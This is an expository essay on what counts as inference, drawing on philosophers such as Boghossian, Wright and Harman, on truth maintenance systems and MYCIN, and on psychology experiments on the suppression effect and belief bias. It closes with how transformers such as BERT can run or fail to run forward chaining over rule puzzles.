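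Wright compares inferring with acting. A woman who wants a beer and believes there is some in the fridge goes to the kitchen. Her desire and belief explain the trip, and she doesn't also have to think that they are good reasons for it. Nor does she need to accept a rule telling her to do what she believes will satisfy her desires. If she regularly and for no reason failed to do such things, we would doubt that she had those desires and beliefs. He thinks basic rules of inference, such as modus ponens, have the same role in inferring as that rule has in acting.

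This gives a reply to the Tortoise. If he says he accepts both of Achilles' premises and the hypothetical, but keeps refusing the conclusion, we have reason to doubt that he accepts the hypothetical. Similarly, the machine that could only store lines had a third line that looked like a rule, but it treated that line like any other text.

Under the Simple Proposal, the forward-chaining program need not think that its premises support its conclusion in order to infer, but it must accept something. Its symbols get their meaning from the people who use them, so the program as it stands probably cannot accept live_w3 in the sense of believing that a wire is live. Wright also does not explain what makes a belief someone's actual reason or, as he admits, what makes a habitual fallacy an inference. Under the proposal, then, the program cannot infer without beliefs, but Wright leaves open exactly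 what else it would need.

*Against the Taking Condition* (McHugh and Way 2016) gives further reasons for dropping the condition. One is that an inference seems rational only if the taking behind it is rational too. If a detective infers from fingerprints on a weapon that the butler did it, she presumably inferred that the fingerprints support this conclusion from something more general about fingerprints and weapons. That earlier inference needed its own rational taking. Treating the taking as an intuition, which may not need justifying, avoids this problem. But intuitions about support still require the concept of support, and it remains unclear how they move the thinker to the conclusion.

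McHugh and Way also reply to an argument for the condition. It would be very odd to say, "My horoscope promised great things, so I will pass the test; but my horoscope does not support that." Hlobil, in *Against Boghossian, Wright, and Broome on Inference*, holds that any account of inference must explain this kind of oddness. One explanation is that inferring includes taking the premises to support the conclusion, so the speaker contradicts herself. McHugh and Way answer that it is just as odd to say, "It will rain, but I have no reason to believe so." Believing something cannot always require a second belief that there is reason for it, because the second belief would need a third, and so on. So both remarks may be irrational without containing a hidden contradiction.

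McHugh and Way keep two weaker ideas. Perhaps a reasoner must not take the premises to fail to support the conclusion, and anyone who infers is committed to the premises supporting it. The program meets the first condition trivially, because definite clauses cannot express negation. The condition would be less trivial if users could mark rules as doubtful and the program skipped those rules. It is less clear whether a program can have commitments. They treat inference as something a thinker does, perhaps with an aim such as finding out what is true, but in this paper they leave open what that activity consists in. Their arguments remove one objection to the claim that the program infers, but they don't show that it does.

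Other philosophers have rejected the condition on the grounds that people know more by inference than it allows. Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, accepts for the sake of argument that taking is coherent but denies that it could plausibly explain all the inferential knowledge we ordinarily credit people with. Siegel, in *Inference without Reckoning*, argues that people regularly make inferences without representing what they are responding to or why. For instance, a woman may conclude that a friend is upset without being able to say what led her to think so.

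### Steps that depend on logical form

The depressive's habit connects only two thoughts and would not carry over to a similar pair about trains, whereas the forward-chaining program applies its instruction to any rule someone gives it. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Inferential Transitions*, base their theory on this kind of difference. In their view, an inference is a step between thoughts that happens because of the thoughts' logical form. An association is a link that repetition can create between any two thoughts, such as a thought about the American president and the thought that the sun will explode. Good reasons do not break an association, but it fades when the two thoughts keep occurring without each other.

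Some argue that much inference is fast and unconscious. In an experiment by Reverberi and colleagues, people read a sentence of the form "If p then q" for two and a half seconds. They then saw p for a twentieth of a second, too briefly to notice, and this made q easier to process. Showing q in the same way did not make p easier to process. In this respect, their minds behaved like the forward-chaining program and not like the backward-running one.

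Another of their examples comes close to a deletion test on people. People who suffer to join a group tend to value it more, although associating it with suffering should make them value it less. The usual explanation is that they reason unconsciously that only a stupid person would suffer to join a poor group, and that they are not stupid. The effect disappears in people who think they are stupid, as expected if they lack the second premise.

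According to Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, the basic kind of inference requires three things:

1. The states at the start and end of the step have parts arranged as in a sentence, unlike a picture.
2. A rule built into the system leads from one to the other because of how the parts are arranged.
3. Nothing else intervenes to cause the step.

A rule is built into a system if the system, except when it breaks down, always goes from anything that fits the rule's "if" part to what fits its "then" part. The system does not have to represent the rule, so Carroll's regress does not start.

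The program that reads its rules from a list meets this definition, because it has a built-in way of going from "h if b₁ and b₂", b₁ and b₂ to h, whatever h and the b's are. The chip with a separate gate for each rule does not meet it. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum say that a system with a built-in routine from "It is raining" to "The streets are wet" would be following a rule but not a logical one, since the routine works only for that content. The gate that leads from live_w3 and up_s3 to live_w4 is such a routine. The two machines give the same answer about lit_l2 for the original eight clauses, but if someone adds the rule "alarm_on if lit_l2", the program derives alarm_on, while the chip needs a new gate to do so.

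Their definition comes from a theory of minds, so applying it to the program assumes that stored clauses can count as thoughts. If stored clauses can, the program infers, and so does the backward-running program, because its bad rule also responds to form. They leave open whether a mind's built-in logic is a respectable one. They also describe a richer kind of inference, in which the thinker is disposed to think "this, *therefore* that". A logician who rejects modus ponens may lack this disposition and still draw conclusions by the rule automatically, without endorsing the steps. A program that stored a line such as "live_w3 and up_s3, therefore live_w4" beside each conclusion would imitate the richer kind, but for the program, drawing a conclusion and endorsing the step would be the same thing.

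Some philosophers think even this requirement is too strong. *Inference in (neuro)cognitive systems* argues that inference needs neither a language-like code nor a mental logic, and that other organisms, parts of minds and potentially some artificial systems can infer. Whether inference needs a language-like code matters for trained neural networks, which have no list of rules to read. But the paper ties representation to information relevant to an organism, and nothing about the light matters to the wiring program itself.

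### Children and animals

Luke reasons about the bicycle without reflecting on whether his premises support his conclusion, and some animals may do the same. The philosopher Hilary Kornblith, whose example Boghossian discusses, contrasts a frog with a bird called the piping plover. A frog that snaps at a metal pellet as though it were a fly will snap at the next one too. A plover pretends to have a broken wing to lure predators from its nest, but stops doing this for a particular animal once it learns that animal is harmless. Kornblith calls this reasoning because the bird combines what it perceives with what it remembers.

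The accounts differ on whether the plover and the program infer. Where a writer does not discuss a case, the table shows the result of applying the account's own conditions to it.

| Account | What makes a step an inference | The wiring program | Luke | The plover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boghossian | The thinker takes the premises to support the conclusion, draws it for that reason and is responsible for doing so | No: it has no aim or taking, and nobody holds it responsible | Yes | No: it lacks the necessary control |
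| Broome | The thinker follows a rule, and the step seems right | No, though a version that checks and withdraws its conclusions might | Yes, if he is open to correction | Only if a step can seem right to it |
| Wright | The thinker accepts the conclusion because they accept the premises | No, unless its symbols are beliefs | Yes | Probably: a smart dog can act for reasons |
| McHugh and Way | Something the thinker does; taking is unnecessary | Undecided: its lack of taking is no objection | Probably | Possibly |
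| Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum | A built-in logical rule responds to the form of the thoughts | Yes, if its clauses count as thoughts; the chip with fixed gates does not infer | Yes, if the step depends on form | Only if its thoughts have sentence-like parts and the step depends on their form |

Boghossian counts children as able to infer by saying that they tacitly take premises to support conclusions. He points out that they use the word "so" early, and guesses that they acquire a notion of one thing following from another when they learn to distinguish appearance from reality, at about three or four. He thinks animals lack the control that would make them responsible. But he is reluctant to rely much on claims about minds we understand so poorly, and this weakens his case for excluding animals as much as his case for including children.

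Melis, in *The Study of Inference in Philosophy and Comparative Psychology*, takes a middle position in which both people and animals can take premises to support a conclusion without reflecting on it. He also warns that researchers looking for deduction in animals must distinguish logic from reasoning. For example, a dog that finds no food under one of two cups and goes straight to the other may have used "one or the other, and not this one", or it may have just moved on to the next place to look. Researchers can settle such a question about the program by reading its rules and editing its premises, but with a dog they have to infer the answer from its behaviour.

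It is unclear whether tacit taking amounts to more than a built-in rule. Boghossian illustrates tacit taking with someone who learns the steps for unlocking a phone and later carries them out without thinking. She can still recall the steps when something goes wrong, so it is natural to say that they guided her all along. Luke may never have learned modus ponens in words, and at four he probably could not state it if challenged. If he still takes his premises to support his conclusion, this may only mean that he is built, or has learned, to go from premises of that form to the conclusion. The forward-chaining program is built to do that too. But Luke does have beliefs about Drew and the tree, and he can change his mind if someone points out that Drew's sister borrowed the bicycle.

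## Withdrawing conclusions in rule systems and in people

If Luke learns that Drew's sister borrowed the bicycle, he loses his reason for thinking that Drew is behind the hedge, and he can drop the conclusion. The forward-chaining program cannot drop a conclusion, because its steps only add symbols to its list. Once it has derived lit_l2, no new fact will make it remove lit_l2.

Gilbert Harman thought that reasoning differs from proof in this respect. *Logic and Reasoning* (Harman, 1984) describes reasoning as a procedure for revising beliefs, in which "there is subtracting as well as adding". Modus ponens preserves truth, but it is not a rule about what to believe. Suppose the electrician accepts all eight clauses, works out that the light l2 is on, and then sees that it is dark. The clauses still entail lit_l2, but she should give up one of them rather than believe that the light is on.

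Harman also pointed out that nobody has any use for most of what follows from their beliefs. If s3 is up, it follows that s3 is up or the moon is made of cheese, and that s3 is up or the moon is made of butter. A person who tried to store every such consequence would have no room for anything else. Harman therefore distinguished explicit beliefs from implicit ones, such as the belief that 10,002 + 1 = 10,003, which most people hold without having thought of it. Lewis observed that people think "This is glass" without going on to think everything that follows. On Harman's view, they are managing their memory sensibly.

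Even the advice to avoid contradictions has exceptions. People who know that they make mistakes ought to believe that at least one of their beliefs is false, and then their beliefs cannot all be true. Someone who discovers a contradiction but has no time to resolve it may do best to keep it isolated for a while. Harman still considered logic relevant to reasoning. In *Change in View* (1986), he held that if someone's beliefs immediately imply a statement, this *can* be a reason to believe it.

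Secular Frontier's *"The Argument from Reason" (2)* (2011) uses Harman's point to criticize Reppert's claim that we ought to draw the conclusion of a valid argument if we accept its premises. In classical logic, contradictory premises entail every statement, so by Reppert's rule a person with two contradictory beliefs ought to believe everything. Such a person ought instead to re-examine the two beliefs.

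By Harman's standard, the wiring program constructs proofs but does not yet reason, because it cannot revise what it has accepted. Programmers gave programs that ability in the 1970s.

### Truth maintenance

Jon Doyle worked out the method as a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. His *Truth Maintenance Systems for Problem Solving* (1977) described algorithms that record why a program holds each of its beliefs, and he published a fuller account in 1979. McAllester (1990), in *Truth Maintenance*, explains that Doyle's system was a module independent of the program that solves the problem and draws the conclusions. The module tracks which conclusions still have support.

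With each conclusion, the module stores a justification, which is a list of the items that a rule used to derive it. An item is IN if the system currently accepts it and OUT if it does not. After a full run of the wiring example, the records look like this:

| Item | Recorded support | Status | Status after up_s3 is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| live_outside, ok_cb1, ok_l2 | Facts | IN | IN |
| up_s3 | Fact | IN | OUT |
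| live_w5 | live_outside | IN | IN |
| live_w3 | live_w5, ok_cb1 | IN | IN |
| live_w4 | live_w3, up_s3 | IN | OUT |
| lit_l2 | live_w4, ok_l2 | IN | OUT |

Suppose someone turns the switch down and withdraws up_s3. The system then takes three steps:

1. It follows the records forwards to find everything that depends on up_s3. The record for live_w4 mentions up_s3, and the record for lit_l2 mentions live_w4.
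2. It marks up_s3, live_w4 and lit_l2 as undecided.
3. It looks for a justification for each of the three whose supports are all IN. It finds none, so all three go OUT.

Neither live_w5 nor live_w3 depends on the switch, so the system never processes them. The lecture slide *Truth-Maintenance Procedure* gives essentially the same steps for the opposite case, in which a program adds a justification. The old records remain, so if someone turns the switch up again, live_w4 and lit_l2 come back IN without the program matching any rules.

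An item can have several justifications, as live_w3 does in the house with two working breakers, and it stays IN as long as at least one justification holds.

The undecided mark matters when rules form a circle. Current can pass through a closed switch in either direction, so the electrician might reasonably add the rule "live_w3 if live_w4 and up_s3". Suppose the only breaker then trips, and someone withdraws ok_cb1. One justification for live_w3 still rests on live_w4, whose own justification rests on live_w3. A system that checked only whether each item had a justification with every support IN would keep both items IN, although no power was reaching either wire. Doyle's system requires well-founded support, which traces to the facts without a circle. The procedure first marks both items as undecided, so neither can support the other, and both go OUT.

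A justification can also list items that must be OUT. The electrician might want the program to assume the bulb is good unless someone reports a fault. The justification for ok_l2 would require fault_l2 to be OUT. When someone adds fault_l2, the system withdraws ok_l2 and then lit_l2. Adding a fact has removed a conclusion, which cannot happen with definite clauses alone. Logicians call this kind of reasoning nonmonotonic.

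When the electrician sees that the lamp is dark, her observation contradicts lit_l2, which the system has marked IN. The system traces the records back from lit_l2 to the four facts it rests on: live_outside, ok_cb1, up_s3 and ok_l2. If the rules are right, at least one of these facts must be false. Doyle called this method dependency-directed backtracking. If the system held a thousand facts about a large building, it would ignore the 996 unrelated to this lamp, whereas a program that undid its latest assumptions one by one might undo hundreds before reaching one of the four.

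Logic does not determine which of the four facts to drop. Harman thought that people make the smallest change that keeps their beliefs coherent and explains as much as possible. If a radio plugged into an outlet on w3 is playing, the electrician will keep live_outside and ok_cb1, which explain the music, and suspect the switch or the bulb. A programmer can only approximate this, for instance by having the system drop the fact that someone checked longest ago. That policy may be crude, but it is deterministic, so a deterministic program can change its conclusions in response to evidence.

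In *A Model for Deliberation, Action and Introspection* (1980), Doyle also addressed the problem of clutter by treating reasoning as a kind of action, so that a program could use reasoning to decide which inferences to make.

### Programs that state their reasons

The same records let a program explain itself. Asked why it accepts lit_l2, the system can print the chain of justifications:

```
lit_l2   because live_w4 and ok_l2
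live_w4  because live_w3 and up_s3
live_w3  because live_w5 and ok_cb1
live_w5  because live_outside
```

The best-known program to do something like this was MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and his colleagues built at Stanford University in the 1970s. It applied several hundred if-then rules, mostly by backward chaining, to identify the bacteria behind serious infections and recommend antibiotics. When MYCIN requested a laboratory result, a doctor could type WHY to see the rule that called for it. Typing HOW showed the rules that had led to a conclusion.

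These explanations were accurate because they came from the rules the program had applied. A program could instead print a plausible explanation unrelated to how it reached its answer, and nothing similar guarantees that a language model's account of its own reasoning is accurate.

MYCIN's explanations were also shallow. William Clancey, who adapted the program for teaching medical students, noted that one rule advised against giving tetracycline to children under eight. The drug stains growing teeth, but the rules didn't include this fact, so MYCIN could display the rule but not the reason for it.

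A truth maintenance system is more open to correction than the plain program, because it withdraws a conclusion when its premises are withdrawn. But it has a related weakness in that it does not check the steps it has on record. If the backward-running program recorded "ok_cb1 because live_w3", the system would keep ok_cb1 for as long as w3 was live. A separate component, such as the proof checker that Tantow and colleagues verified, would have to reject the step. A program with both would come closer to meeting Broome's requirement that a step must seem right to the reasoner, insofar as seeming right consists in being open to correction.

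### The library experiment

People also withdraw conclusions, sometimes when the conclusion still follows. Byrne (1989), in *Suppressing valid inferences with conditionals*, told participants that if a student has an essay to write, she will study late in the library, and that she has an essay to write. Asked what followed, 96 per cent concluded that she will study late in the library. Other participants also read an additional condition, "If the library stays open, she will study late in the library", and only 38 per cent of them drew the conclusion, although it still followed from the original premises by modus ponens. When the extra sentence gave an alternative reason for studying, "If she has a textbook to read, she will study late in the library", the figure stayed at 96 per cent.

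Kristien Dieussaert and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2000 with more participants. Stenning and van Lambalgen's *Human Reasoning and Cognitive Science* (2008) reports the percentage of these participants who made each of two valid and two invalid inferences.

| Inference | No extra sentence | Textbook sentence | Library sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essay, so she will study (valid) | 90 | 94 | 60 |
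| She will not study, so no essay (valid) | 69 | 69 | 44 |
| She will study, so essay (invalid) | 53 | 16 | 55 |
| No essay, so she will not study (invalid) | 49 | 22 | 49 |

The library sentence made people less willing to draw the valid conclusions, and the textbook sentence made them less willing to draw the invalid ones. The two sentences have the same grammatical form. Byrne concluded that people cannot be applying formal rules, because such rules would treat the two sentences alike.

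### Rules in the mind

The psychologist Lance Rips had developed the kind of theory Byrne was attacking. *The Psychology of Proof* (1994) describes his computer program PSYCOP, which was meant to reason as people do. It has a small set of rules, including modus ponens, and applies some of them forwards, as soon as their premises appear, much as the wiring program does. Other rules, such as the one that leads from p to "p or q", would produce endless trivial conclusions if applied freely, so PSYCOP uses them only when they are needed to reach a conclusion it is trying to prove. This avoids the clutter Harman worried about.

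The theory predicts that a conclusion is harder to reach if its proof takes more steps. PSYCOP has no rule for the valid inference from "if s3 is up, l2 is lit" and "l2 is not lit" to "s3 is not up". It has to suppose that s3 is up, derive that l2 is lit, and reject the supposition because of the contradiction. People do find this inference harder. *Conditionals, Context, and the Suppression Effect* (Cariani and Rips, 2015) cites a review of experiments in which between 89 and 100 per cent of adults accepted modus ponens, and between 41 and 81 per cent accepted this inference.

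To predict what percentage of people would judge an argument correctly, Rips estimated the chance that a person would successfully use each rule when a proof needed it. If an argument's only proof needs two rules, and the chances are 0.9 and 0.8, the model predicts that 72 per cent of people will find the proof, and a few others will guess correctly. The predictions matched the differences in difficulty well when Rips compared them with students' judgements of 32 arguments. But he estimated the chances from the same judgements, so the match is weaker evidence than a successful prediction of new data would be.

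### Mental models

Byrne preferred a theory that she had developed with the British psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird. On their account, people imagine the possibilities that the premises allow, draw a conclusion from them and look for a counterexample. Johnson-Laird and Savary (1999) illustrate the logic with a problem in which the premises eliminate all but one of four possibilities, so whatever holds in the remaining one must be true. The same method reduced the 256 cases of the wiring example to one.

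Since people cannot keep many possibilities in mind, the theory says that they normally represent only some of them, and represent what is true in each while neglecting what is false. It therefore predicts particular mistakes. Suppose that one of these statements about a hand of cards is true and the other is false:

- If there is a king in the hand, there is an ace.
- If there is no king in the hand, there is an ace.

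There is no ace, although nearly everyone concludes that there is one. A conditional of this kind is false only if its "if" part is true and its "then" part is false. If the statement about having a king is false, there is a king and no ace. If the other statement is false, there is no king and no ace. People apparently imagine a hand with a king and an ace, and a hand with an ace and no king, and notice that both contain an ace.

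A theory based on valid rules can explain why people miss a conclusion, but it has more difficulty explaining why they agree on a wrong one. *Co-reference and reasoning* found more of these shared wrong conclusions, and also found that people reason faster and more accurately when the premises are all about one person, such as Mark, who is either kneeling by the fire or looking at the television.

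According to the theory, the extra sentence in the library experiment reminds people that the library might be closed. They then imagine that she will study there if she has an essay *and* the library is open. With the textbook sentence, they imagine that she will study there if she has an essay *or* a textbook. This explanation fits the results, but Chan and Chua (1994) objected in *Suppression of Valid Inferences* that neither theory had a principled account of how people choose an interpretation.

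### Rules with exceptions

Keith Stenning, a cognitive scientist, and Michiel van Lambalgen, a logician, think that Byrne's conclusion rests on a mistake about logical form. They think people have to work out a sentence's logical form before they can reason from it, and that the English wording does not settle what that form is. Their example is a notice in London Underground trains, which tells passengers to press the alarm button in an emergency and adds that the driver will stop if any part of the train is in a station. Taken literally, the second sentence means that no train could ever leave a station. Passengers understand it to mean that the driver will stop if someone presses the button *and* part of the train is in a station. Kowalski, who gave them the example, likewise criticizes psychological experiments that treat the English form of a conditional as its logical form.

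Stenning and van Lambalgen read an everyday conditional as "if A, and nothing abnormal is the case, then B". In a notation like that of the wiring program, the plain version of the library problem becomes:

```
essay
study if essay and not abnormal1
```

Each statement can be true, false or undecided, and all of them start as undecided. People assume that nothing abnormal is the case unless they have a rule for deriving it. Each pass applies van Emden and Kowalski's operator, extended to three values. On the first pass, "essay" becomes true because it is a fact, and "abnormal1" becomes false because no rule leads to it. On the second pass, "study" becomes true. A third pass changes nothing, so this is the fixed point, and the conclusion is that she will study late.

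The library sentence adds a rule of its own and also draws attention to what could go wrong:

```
study if open and not abnormal2
abnormal1 if not open
abnormal2 if not essay
```

The problem gives no information about whether the library is open, so "open" and "abnormal1" both remain undecided. The rule from "essay" to "study" needs "abnormal1" to be false, and the rule from "open" to "study" needs the library to be open. Neither rule can be applied, so "study" also remains undecided. Together the rules amount to "she will study late if and only if she has an essay and the library is open", so a person who uses them is right not to conclude that she will study late.

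The textbook sentence adds the rule "study if textbook and not abnormal2". A missing textbook does not stop anyone from writing an essay, so no rule leads from "not textbook" to an abnormality. Both abnormalities are false, and "study" becomes true as before. The same method explains the invalid inferences. If we know only that she has no essay, and assume that she studies late only if some rule leads to it, "study" becomes false. Once the textbook sentence is added, she might have a textbook, so "study" is undecided, which fits the fall from 49 to 22 per cent.

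During a run, values change only from undecided to true or false, never back. The conclusion disappears because adding a sentence changes the rules, and the new rules have a different fixed point.

*Semantic interpretation as computation in nonmonotonic logic* (2005) showed that a neural network can compute this fixed point. Each statement has two units, one active if the statement is true and the other if it is false. Neither is active while the statement is undecided. Reading the text builds the connections directly from its sentences, without training on examples, and activation then spreads until nothing changes. Reasoning backwards from "she will not study" is more complex in this network than reasoning forwards, which may be why fewer people manage it.

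Stenning and van Lambalgen also support their account with conversations in which participants explained their answers. Told that she will not study late, one participant said, "Either she has a very short essay to write or no essay." The very short essay is an exception that was not in the premises. Dieussaert's team let people give compound answers. Given "she will study late" and the textbook sentence, 91 per cent answered "she has an essay or a textbook to read", a careful answer that a yes-or-no question would have hidden.

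### Later verdicts

In *Counterexamples and the suppression of inferences*, Byrne and colleagues (1999) ran four more experiments to compare explanations of the suppression effect. In *How knowledge interferes with reasoning*, Neth and Beller (1999) replicated the effect and found that people could put their background knowledge into formally correct wording. Suppression is therefore well established, but its explanation is still disputed.

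Cariani and Rips hold that modus ponens is certain to work only while the context stays the same, and that an extra sentence can change the context. On their theory, "If it was raining, Alicia got wet" means that she got wet in every relevant situation in which it was raining. People initially consider only typical situations, but a sentence about Alicia's umbrella leads them to consider others in which it rained and she stayed dry. The argument fails because the range of situations changed partway through.

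One experiment tested the idea on 16 students by adding the single sentence "Alicia might have remembered her umbrella". Agreement with the conclusion that she got wet fell from 92 to 56 per cent, although the new sentence was not a conditional and contradicted nothing. In the other experiment, students read that Alicia did not get wet if she remembered her umbrella. In about 90 per cent of answers, they then accepted the weaker conclusion that she either remembered it or got wet. They were still reasoning from the premises, and had found a conclusion that held in the wider range of situations.

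Cariani and Rips criticise the mental-model theory as too flexible because it lets one conditional stand for ten different sets of possibilities, with few limits on which applies. They also object to Stenning and van Lambalgen's assumption that the only abnormalities are those someone has mentioned. Alicia might also have stayed dry because she wore a raincoat or stood under an awning, even if no one mentioned either. It may be reasonable to treat whatever a customer database omits as false, but in a conversation the listener has to assume that the speaker would have mentioned anything relevant. They think a theory should explain how people make that assumption.

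Other researchers explain suppression by probability: the library sentence makes people less confident in the original conditional. But people usually accept plain modus ponens even though they know that all kinds of conditionals have exceptions. In an earlier experiment by Rips, people who had to judge whether a conclusion necessarily followed were willing to infer that a car hitting a brick wall would speed up if a conditional said so. They were just as willing to infer this as to infer that the car would stop.

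Instructions affect whether people draw a conclusion. When Denise Cummins encouraged people to reason as they would in everyday life, they were reluctant to conclude that someone who often eats candy has cavities. Cariani and Rips reused four of Cummins's conditionals but told participants to judge whether the conclusion must be true, and agreement was 93 to 100 per cent. Content still has some influence under strict instructions, as three experiments that used them found agreement as low as 71, 84 and 75 per cent for controversial or implausible conditionals. Khemlani (2020) reports in *New research on factual and counterfactual conditionals* that Orlando Espino and Byrne have since found that suppression also affects inferences about what would have happened. *Knowledge of Examples Affects Conditional Reasoning with Mathematical Content* (2025) reports that background knowledge also influences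 reasoning in mathematics, where exceptions should not matter.

### Belief bias

Jonathan Evans, Julie Barston and Paul Pollard studied a less defensible influence in *On the Conflict between Logic and Belief in Syllogistic Reasoning* (1983). They asked people whether conclusions followed from premises, and varied separately whether the argument was valid and whether the conclusion was believable. One valid argument had the premises that no addictive things are inexpensive and that some cigarettes are inexpensive. Its conclusion was that some cigarettes are not addictive, which most people reject. An invalid argument used the same premises to conclude that some addictive things are not cigarettes. This is true, but it does not follow, because the premises could both be true even if expensive cigarettes were the only addictive things.

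Over three experiments, people accepted the conclusions at these rates:

| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 89% | 56% |
| Invalid argument | 71% | 10% |

Validity affected acceptance in both columns, so people were responding to the logic to some extent. But they accepted an invalid argument for a believable conclusion more often than a valid argument for an unbelievable one. Belief changed the acceptance rate by 61 points for invalid arguments and by 33 points for valid ones.

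Evans and his colleagues suggested that people examine an argument closely mainly when they dislike its conclusion. Chad Dube, Caren Rotello and Evan Heit argued in 2010 that a believable conclusion makes people readier to answer "valid" without changing their ability to tell valid from invalid arguments. On either account, some participants accepted a conclusion because they already believed it. They did not rely on the premises, so they failed the dependence requirement, as did the pessimist who always expects to find the bakery shut.

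### Whether human inference is a causal process

These experiments resemble the deletion tests on the wiring program. Researchers change one thing, such as a sentence, the believability of a conclusion or the instructions, and see whether people still reach the conclusion. These changes alter people's answers, so the premises are among the causes of what they conclude. This supports Lewis's view that rational grounds must help to cause a belief, against Anscombe's attempt to separate reasons from causes.

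In the belief-bias experiments, the logical relation between premises and conclusion had a causal effect on people's answers, and so did their prior opinions. Whether a person reasons well depends on which influence prevails, as Grünbaum said of warranted belief. The experiments therefore give no support to Haldane's early fear that a caused belief cannot be a reasoned one.

Rips's theory runs as a computer program, and Stenning and van Lambalgen's runs as a network of simple units. Although the theories are rivals, both reproduce patterns in human answers, including some of the mistakes, by steps that respond only to the form in which the sentences are stored. This does not prove that brains take the same steps, since quite different mechanisms can produce similar percentages. It also does not show whether people must, in addition, see that their premises support their conclusions. Participants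 in the conversations often gave reasons for their answers, but people can give a reason afterward that played no part in producing the answer.

The experiments leave open whether human inference is deterministic. When 60 per cent of a group draw a conclusion, each member may have been certain to answer as they did, or each may have had a 60 per cent chance of drawing it. Stenning and van Lambalgen warn that group percentages reveal little about any individual, and want researchers to compare one person's answers across all four kinds of inference. Even that would not settle the question, because someone who believes in free choice can accept that premises and prejudices influence people while denying that they determine people's answers. To rule this out, an experimenter would have to return a person to exactly the same state and ask again. That is easy to do with the wiring program but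 not with a person, who remembers the first question.

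## Deduction in trained neural networks

As with the wiring program, an engineer can return a trained neural network to the same state and ask it the same question again. But nobody wrote "live_w4 if live_w3 and up_s3" into the network, or instructions for applying such rules. Whatever it does with rules comes from training on examples, so there is no short list of instructions to use in a soundness proof. Researchers have to test experimentally whether a network's conclusions follow from the premises and depend on them.

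### A fixed calculation and an optional random draw

A language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, calculates a score for each token (a word or part of a word) that might come next in a text. It calculates these scores from the text and a very large set of stored numbers called weights. During training, a program repeatedly compares the model's prediction with the token that actually came next and adjusts the weights to make that token more likely. The weights stay the same while people use the model, so the same text gives the same scores, apart from small rounding differences on some hardware.

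A second step turns the scores into a choice. It divides each score by a setting called the temperature, T, and converts the results into probabilities:

```
P(token i) = exp(sᵢ / T) / (exp(s₁ / T) + exp(s₂ / T) + …)
```

Suppose a model reads the eight wiring clauses and the question of whether l2 is lit, then gives "yes" a score of 2, "no" a score of 0, and other tokens no chance. The probability of "yes" is 88 per cent at temperature 1, 73 per cent at temperature 2 and 98 per cent at temperature 0.5. Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager explain in *How LLMs Might Think* (2026) that at temperature zero the model always outputs the most likely token, so the same prompt always gets the same response. At higher temperatures, the computer draws a token at random according to the probabilities. Either way, it adds the token to the text and runs the model again to get the next one.

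A language model is therefore a deterministic function, and its users decide whether to add randomness. Drawing agenda items at random changed only the order of the wiring program's steps, but sampling at random from a language model can change its answer. At temperature 1, the model in the example would wrongly answer "no" about one time in eight. Temperature zero would prevent this error, but if "no" had the higher score, the model would be wrong every time.

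### One round of rules per layer

Most current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. Each token has its own list of numbers. In every layer, a step called attention passes information between tokens, and the layer then updates the lists.

Such a stack can carry out forward chaining. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, proved this for BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018, by setting its weights by hand. The first layer sorts the text into facts, rules and a question. Each later layer finds the rules whose conditions are all marked true and marks their conclusions true, which is equivalent to applying van Emden and Kowalski's operator once.

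Zhang and colleagues proved that a version with n layers can solve any of their problems that needs at most n − 2 rounds. The wiring example needs four rounds, which add live_w5, live_w3, live_w4 and lit_l2 in turn, so six layers are enough. They also built the standard 12-layer version, which solved every problem that needed up to ten rounds.

The forward-chaining program repeats its loop as long as it has items to process, whereas a network has a fixed number of layers. Vompa and Tammet (2026) note in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* that, under standard assumptions about computational difficulty, no such network can directly solve every problem about definite clauses. A model can get past this limit by writing down intermediate conclusions, because it runs all its layers again for each new token, with the tokens it has already written as part of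 the input.

### Shortcuts that training found

A network with hand-set weights can run the algorithm, but training may produce different weights. Zhang and colleagues studied this with puzzles about Alice. Each puzzle has between 5 and 30 symbols, which are adjectives such as "happy". It gives facts, rules with one to three conditions each, and a question that takes at most six rounds to settle. The wiring example is one of these puzzles with different vocabulary.

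They generated puzzles in two ways. For "rules-first" puzzles, they chose facts and rules at random and worked out the answer by forward chaining. For "answers-first" puzzles, they decided at random which symbols would be true and then chose facts and rules to fit. Either method can produce any puzzle of this kind, but some puzzles are more common under one method than the other. The table shows what percentage BERT answered correctly after training, where guessing would score about 50:

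| Training puzzles | Test puzzles | No rounds needed | 2 rounds | 4 rounds | 6 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules-first | Rules-first | 99.9 | 99.7 | 98.3 | 95.5 |
| Rules-first | Answers-first | 99.8 | 99.3 | 90.4 | 57.3 |
| Answers-first | Answers-first | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Answers-first | Rules-first | 97.3 | 53.0 | 59.5 | 69.2 |
| Both | Both | 99.9 | 99.8 | 98.8 | 95.6 |
| Both | Answers-first, with more alternative proofs | 98.1 | 92.5 | 65.8 | 55.2 |

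Zhang and colleagues trained BERT on logic puzzles generated by one of two methods. It did well on new puzzles generated the same way and badly on puzzles generated the other way. Training on both kinds seemed to help, but BERT did worse again when the researchers slightly changed one of the methods. A network that ran forward chaining would have scored the same on all the puzzles, because modus ponens works the same way however a puzzle is generated.

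BERT had learned clues that tend to go with the right answer, such as the number of rules. Adding a rule to a set of definite clauses never removes a conclusion, so questions about puzzles with more rules are more likely to have the answer "yes". The answer was "yes" for 93 per cent of rules-first puzzles with 80 rules. Zhang and colleagues then made a training set in which the number of rules was almost useless for predicting the answer. After training on this set, BERT's accuracy on the hardest answers-first puzzles rose from 57 to 68 per cent. Removing every clue was impractical because clues can combine. Balancing just one combination of three clues would have required at least 55 times as many puzzles.

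Editing the premises would show that a network of this kind isn't deducing its answers, as it did for the program that counted the lines in its file. Deleting up_s3 from the wiring example only reduces the number of facts from four to three, so a network that relies on such totals will hardly change its answer, although lit_l2 no longer follows. The network fails the dependence requirement even on the puzzles it gets right, because its answers depend on the number of premises and not on what they imply.

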